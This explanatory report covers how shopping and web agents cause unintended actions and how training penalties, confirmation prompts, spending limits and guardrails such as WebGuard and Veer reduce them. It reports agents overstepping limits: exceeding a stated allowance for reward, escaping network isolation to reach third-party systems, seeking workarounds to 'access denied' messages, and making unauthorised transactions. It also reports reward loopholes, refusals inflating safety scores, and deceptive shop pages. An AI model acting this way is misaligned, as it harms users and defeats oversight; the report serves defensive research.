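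Many sites restrict automated access in their terms of service, and some also block it. Yang and colleagues' blacklist keeps the agent away from sites that block it effectively, but not from sites that forbid bots in their terms and still load normally. Their official test scores also relied on a service that solves CAPTCHAs, which site owners use to keep bots out.

Site owners have trouble telling agents apart from customers once an agent is logged in to a user's account. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, points out that shops usually check a customer's identity only at login. Everything after that looks like the customer's own activity, so a shop can't easily apply different rules to agents or work out afterwards whether a person or an agent placed an order.

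Agents also make old security flaws riskier. Few gym members would have looked for a missing permission check in the booking system, but an agent found one while trying to be helpful. ASD warns online services that agents may find and exploit such flaws quickly and at scale, and advises them to scan their software for flaws and properly verify who is making each request.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

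At present, the user usually pays for an agent's mistaken purchase. Kiplinger compares the agent to someone given the user's credit card: the bank regards that person's purchases as authorised even if they buy the wrong thing. The article names only one card provider, American Express, that covers incorrect purchases by AI. Otherwise, the user needs the shop to agree to cancel the order or accept a return, and may have to pay for delivery.

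This information comes largely from Painter, whose company has an interest in stricter identity checks, and the rules may differ between countries and banks. A purchase by a thief who has taken over the user's account also differs from a mistake by the user's own agent, although the two may look alike in the shop's records.

Liability is less clear when the agent harms someone else, as in the gym incident, where a customer lost first place in the queue. Legal experts cited by 紫牛新闻 consider it unsettled in Australia whether the user, the AI developer or the maker of the flawed booking software would be liable. The agent itself can't be liable because software isn't a legal person.

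## Reducing unintended actions in training and use

The most dependable measures limit what an agent can do, because they work regardless of what the agent has learned. Penalties during training and checks during use cover the actions that an agent must be allowed to take but could take wrongly.

### Limits to set before training

A developer who trains on live websites can set several limits in advance:

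- **Run each attempt in an isolated browser that can reach only the training sites.** The isolation has to hold against an agent that looks for a way out. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents looking for task solutions exploited infrastructure flaws, got around their network isolation and reached third-party systems.
- **Use accounts with few permissions.** A training account for a shop needs no saved card, and its email address shouldn't belong to a real person.
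- **End tasks before payment.** The task can be to put the sofa in the cart instead of ordering it. The agent can practise checkout on a self-hosted shop.
- **Limit the traffic to each site as well as the total.** A GRPO group of five can open the same small shop five times at once.

### A penalty for side effects

Let $S(\tau)$ be 1 if an attempt completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let $I(\tau)$ be 1 if the attempt causes any side effect. A simple reward that discourages side effects is

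$$R(\tau) = S(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the agent can buy the sofa hastily, which succeeds 80% of the time but adds something unwanted 40% of the time. It can also check the cart first, which succeeds 70% of the time and has a side effect 5% of the time. Or it can stop immediately. The average rewards are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Buy hastily | Check the cart first | Do nothing |
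|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.2 | **0.72** | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | **0.65** | 0 |
| 20 | −7.20 | −0.30 | **0** |

Checking the cart is best when $\lambda$ is between about 0.29 and 14. Below that range, the penalty is too small for checking to make up for the purchases it loses. Above it, even a careful agent loses more from its occasional accidents than it gains from its successes, so training favours doing nothing.

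The safe range for the penalty is much narrower for a weak agent. If an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and causes a side effect in 20%, any penalty above 0.5 makes doing nothing the better choice. Recovering from this is hard because GRPO gets no learning signal once every attempt in a group stops immediately. It therefore makes sense to warm up the agent first and raise the penalty gradually.

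GRPO complicates this further because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds cleanly, three do nothing and one has a side effect without buying the sofa. With a penalty of 1, the success gets an advantage of +1.58 and the idle attempts get 0. With a penalty of 10, the success gets +0.68 and the idle attempts get +0.44, so training reinforces doing nothing about two-thirds as strongly as buying the sofa.

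*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots in a simulated world, avoids this by normalising the reward and the safety cost separately:

$$A_i^{\text{safe}} = A_i^{\text{reward}} - \eta A_i^{\text{cost}}.$$

In the same example with $\eta = 1$, the clean success gets +2.5, the idle attempts get 0 and the attempt with the side effect gets −2.5, whatever units the developer uses for the cost. Training also adjusts $\eta$ according to how far the violation rate in the latest batch of attempts exceeds a limit, so the developer chooses an acceptable rate, such as 1%, instead of guessing the right penalty.

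This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) applies it to web agents, but its constraints cover the number of requests, delays and failures, not harm to the user. A limit on the average also treats all violations alike. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a violation may be rare but catastrophic. For example, a 1% limit would allow an agent to empty a user's bank account in one of every hundred attempts.

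Another option, similar to the completion-under-policy measure, is to reward only attempts that succeed without a side effect. Doing nothing then never earns more than trying. But harmless and harmful failures both earn 0, so the reward gives an agent no incentive to avoid side effects when it is likely to fail.

### Experiments with safety terms

Very few experiments have added a safety term to a web agent's reward and counted its side effects before and after. The closest evidence comes from agents that use software tools or operate a desktop.

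Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated office workflows. In one, the agent completes computing jobs and can send some of them to an outside service, up to an allowance stated in its instructions. Exceeding the allowance lets the agent complete more work and earn more reward. Shen trained one copy of the model with a reward for the work alone and another with an added penalty of 1 for any violation. A program checked the whole history of each attempt, so the agent couldn't escape the penalty by undoing a violation.

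| | Before training | Trained on work only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Tasks completed within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of work done, low allowance | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Share of work done, higher allowance | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last row suggests that the penalised agent learned the rule instead of avoiding the outside service. When the instructions allowed more requests, it used them and did almost as much work as the unpenalised agent. Each rate comes from only 48 attempts, so the true violation rate after training with the penalty could easily be 15%.

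The penalty helped only partly when it was added after an agent had already learned to break the limit, which is a reason to include it from the start. Removing most of the tasks that reward violations may not be enough either. When such tasks made up 25% of the training mix, 97.9% of attempts at the restricted task eventually broke the limit for extra reward.

The restraint also carried over to other kinds of task, though unevenly. In workflows where the rules for evidence and approval changed partway through, the penalised agent completed the task within the rules in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the unpenalised agent. In a harder transfer, from reporting tasks to resource tasks, the penalty lowered the rate of profitable violations only from 45.2% to 27.4%.

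Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained SCOPE, a 9-billion-parameter desktop agent. They define a reward that multiplies success by safety, but they used only ordinary tasks without planted hazards for reinforcement learning. The safety training came from the imitation stage, which used 2,199 ordinary demonstrations, 460 demonstrations in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals.

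| Stage | Tasks completed (OSWorld) | Attacks avoided (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| After imitation | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the safety gain. Without them, the agent avoided only 13.0% of attacks. However, the measure also counts an attack as avoided if the agent refused a harmless request or failed, so some of the gain may come from the agent stopping too readily.

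In the last row, success-only reinforcement learning lowered attack avoidance by only 2 points, whereas in Shen's experiment it nearly tripled violations. This is probably because Shen's tasks rewarded the agent for breaking the rules and SCOPE's didn't. If so, the choice of training tasks matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

A developer can also choose the penalty weight by experiment. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) penalises search agents for queries that resemble harmful ones. It tests three weights and keeps the one that makes searches safest without reducing answer accuracy.

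### Training the agent to ask or stop

In some training tasks, the right next step should be to ask the user a question. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with two actions for this. It uses "clarify" to ask about an ambiguous request before continuing, and "call_user" to hand control back to the user at a critical screen, such as a payment or deletion. The agent learns from demonstrations when to use each one. *InquireMobile* (2025) adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for choosing "call_user" at the steps labelled with that action.

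A reward for whole attempts needs a small cost for asking, or the agent will ask about everything. Suppose a question costs $c$ and always leads to a correct purchase, while an unwanted purchase earns no success reward and incurs the penalty $\lambda$. If the chance that the user would object is $q$, asking is better when

$$q(1+\lambda) > c.$$

If the penalty is 1 for an action the user objects to and 0.1 for asking first, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above 5%. Training also needs a simulated user who answers the agent's questions, and tasks where that user should say no.

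These rewards also have loopholes. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised the model when its reply to a malicious request contained the marker for a tool call, and found that the model could still try to call the tool without the marker. A penalty should therefore depend on what the software did rather than on whether the marker appears.

### Confirmation before consequential actions

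A model like the one in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* only proposes actions, and separate software carries them out, so that software can ask the user to confirm before placing an order. OpenAI combined such prompts with refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring in its first browser agent, according to its *Operator System Card*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more recent measurements. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software, with and without a written policy on when to ask for approval. The table shows how often two of them caused harm:

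| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and a small one to the newer model, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. OpenAI also penalises unauthorised actions during training, but so much else changed between the two models that the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone.

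Even with the policy, GPT-6 Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one test in 23. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused records, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. The figures count only harmful outcomes, so they don't measure how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have, or how often it asked needlessly.

### Limits on sites and spending

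A payment card with a $700 limit caps spending even if the agent ignores an instruction not to spend more than that. Agents do sometimes look for ways around obstacles. In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent met a warning or an "access denied" message during office work. In 64% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do what the message ruled out, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but a barrier that exists only in the prompt would be even easier to get around.

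A list of permitted sites protects against fake shops and limits where an agent could send private data. Neither the list nor a spending limit prevents mistakes within its bounds. For example, an agent with a $700 limit could buy a $600 sofa and add an unwanted $100 warranty.

### Predicting what an action will do

Confirmation requires knowing which actions are consequential. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, built a dataset for training models to predict this. It contains 4,939 actions on 193 real websites, each labelled by trained annotators:

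- **Safe:** the action changes nothing lasting, such as a search.
- **Low risk:** the effect is minor and reversible, such as adding an item to a cart.
- **High risk:** the effect is significant or irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting an account.

The guardrail model sees the page and the proposed action, and predicts the label before the browser acts. The user chooses which level should trigger a pause, then approves, rejects or changes the action. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on part of the data and tested it on the rest:

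| Test actions | Accuracy, before → after | High-risk actions caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar sites | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |
| New sites of a familiar kind | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| Rarely visited sites | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
| New kinds of site | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions caught rose from 20% to 76%. The small model beat much larger models without special training, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer models may do better. It missed a third of the high-risk actions on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from the training data. A guardrail that catches 90% of high-risk actions has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten such actions. Zheng, Liao and colleagues don't consider their model reliable enough for high-stakes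 use.

It also raises false alarms. It tended to mark a "Checkout" button as high risk, although the button only opened the next page. The labels also don't take the user's request into account, so an order the user wants and one with an added subscription are both high risk.

Veer, a system from Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, compares the predicted consequence with the request. It is designed for cases where the action is right but the page is in the wrong state, such as checking out with a warranty that the shop added automatically:

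1. Veer records what the user's request authorises. Nothing on a web page can extend this.
2. Before each action, a language model predicts the consequence from the current page and relevant earlier ones.
3. If the consequence goes beyond the request, Veer plans how to correct the page, for example by removing the warranty.
4. It carries out the plan one step at a time and checks each result, then lets the agent continue.

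The researchers tested Veer on imitation sites with deceptive designs:

| Test | Deception succeeded, without → with Veer | Task completed safely, without → with Veer |
|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one deceptive design | 29.5% → 4.5% | 60.2% → 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several at once | 54.4% → 14.7% | 38.2% → 67.6% |
| WebDecept, shopping | 37.5% → 0.3% | 28.6% → 41.0% |

Correcting the page worked much better than blocking the action. In the first test, a version of Veer that only blocked actions completed 51.1% of tasks, compared with 86.4% for the full system. On WebDecept, a shop that covertly added a donation to the cart fooled the agent in 37 of 45 tasks without Veer and never with it.

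The first test had 22 conditions, but its gains come from a narrower range of deception. The unprotected agent fell for only seven of the conditions, and two consent screens on a health site account for over half of the improvement. Veer also can't correct something that leaves no trace on the page, such as a charge that exists only on the shop's server.

The software can also make agents more resistant to harmful pages. In Wu and colleagues' controlled comparisons, filtering the page before the model reads it and keeping each plan tied to the user's goal each helped.

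### What the checks cost

False alarms easily outnumber real ones because few actions are consequential. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are high risk, and a guardrail flags 90% of them along with 5% of the harmless steps. The user gets 18 useful prompts and 49 needless ones. If the user responds by reading only half of the prompts, they will review 9 of the 20 high-risk steps. A single prompt before payment is probably safer than one at every button, because the user is more likely to read it.

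Checks also take time. Notebookcheck notes that the safeguards running alongside GPT-6 Astra will sometimes flag harmless work as misuse and slow it down. On a shopping site, the price can change while the agent waits for the user's approval, so the software has to check the cart again afterward.

A check can also miss what the agent misses. If the agent hasn't noticed a subscription, its confirmation message won't mention it, and the user will approve an incomplete description. In the TrickyArena tests, one deceptive design on a news site fooled the agent every time under all seven defences, including Veer, although only three tasks included that design. As with a second judge in training, it helps to give the check different information, such as the shop's order summary or the pending bank charge.

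### A checklist for a shopping agent

Suppose a user wants one black leather sofa for at most $700, including delivery. A cautious setup would be:

1. **Account.** Create a shop account with the right delivery address and no saved cards. Don't give the agent access to the user's email.
2. **Money.** Use a virtual card that works once and has a $700 limit.
3. **Sites.** Allow a few named shops and their payment pages, and block everything else.
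4. **Free actions.** Let the agent search, compare products and change the cart without asking.
5. **Cart check.** Before payment, have separate software read the cart. It should contain one sofa that meets the request, with no warranty, donation or recurring charge. Remove any extras and check again.
6. **Confirmation.** Show the user the shop's own summary, with the seller, total price, delivery date and return terms. If any of these change after approval, ask again.
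7. **Payment errors.** If the page freezes after the agent presses "Pay", look in the order history before trying again. A blind retry could buy a second sofa.
8. **Stopping.** Return control to the user if the site asks for unexpected personal data, shows a CAPTCHA or requires a higher payment.
9. **Final check.** Confirm that the account has exactly one new order and that the charge matches the approved total.
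10. **Testing.** Before using real money, run the whole setup on an imitation shop with preselected extras, changing prices and false error messages. Count unwanted purchases and needless stops separately, because an agent that never buys anything would pass a test that counts only the first.
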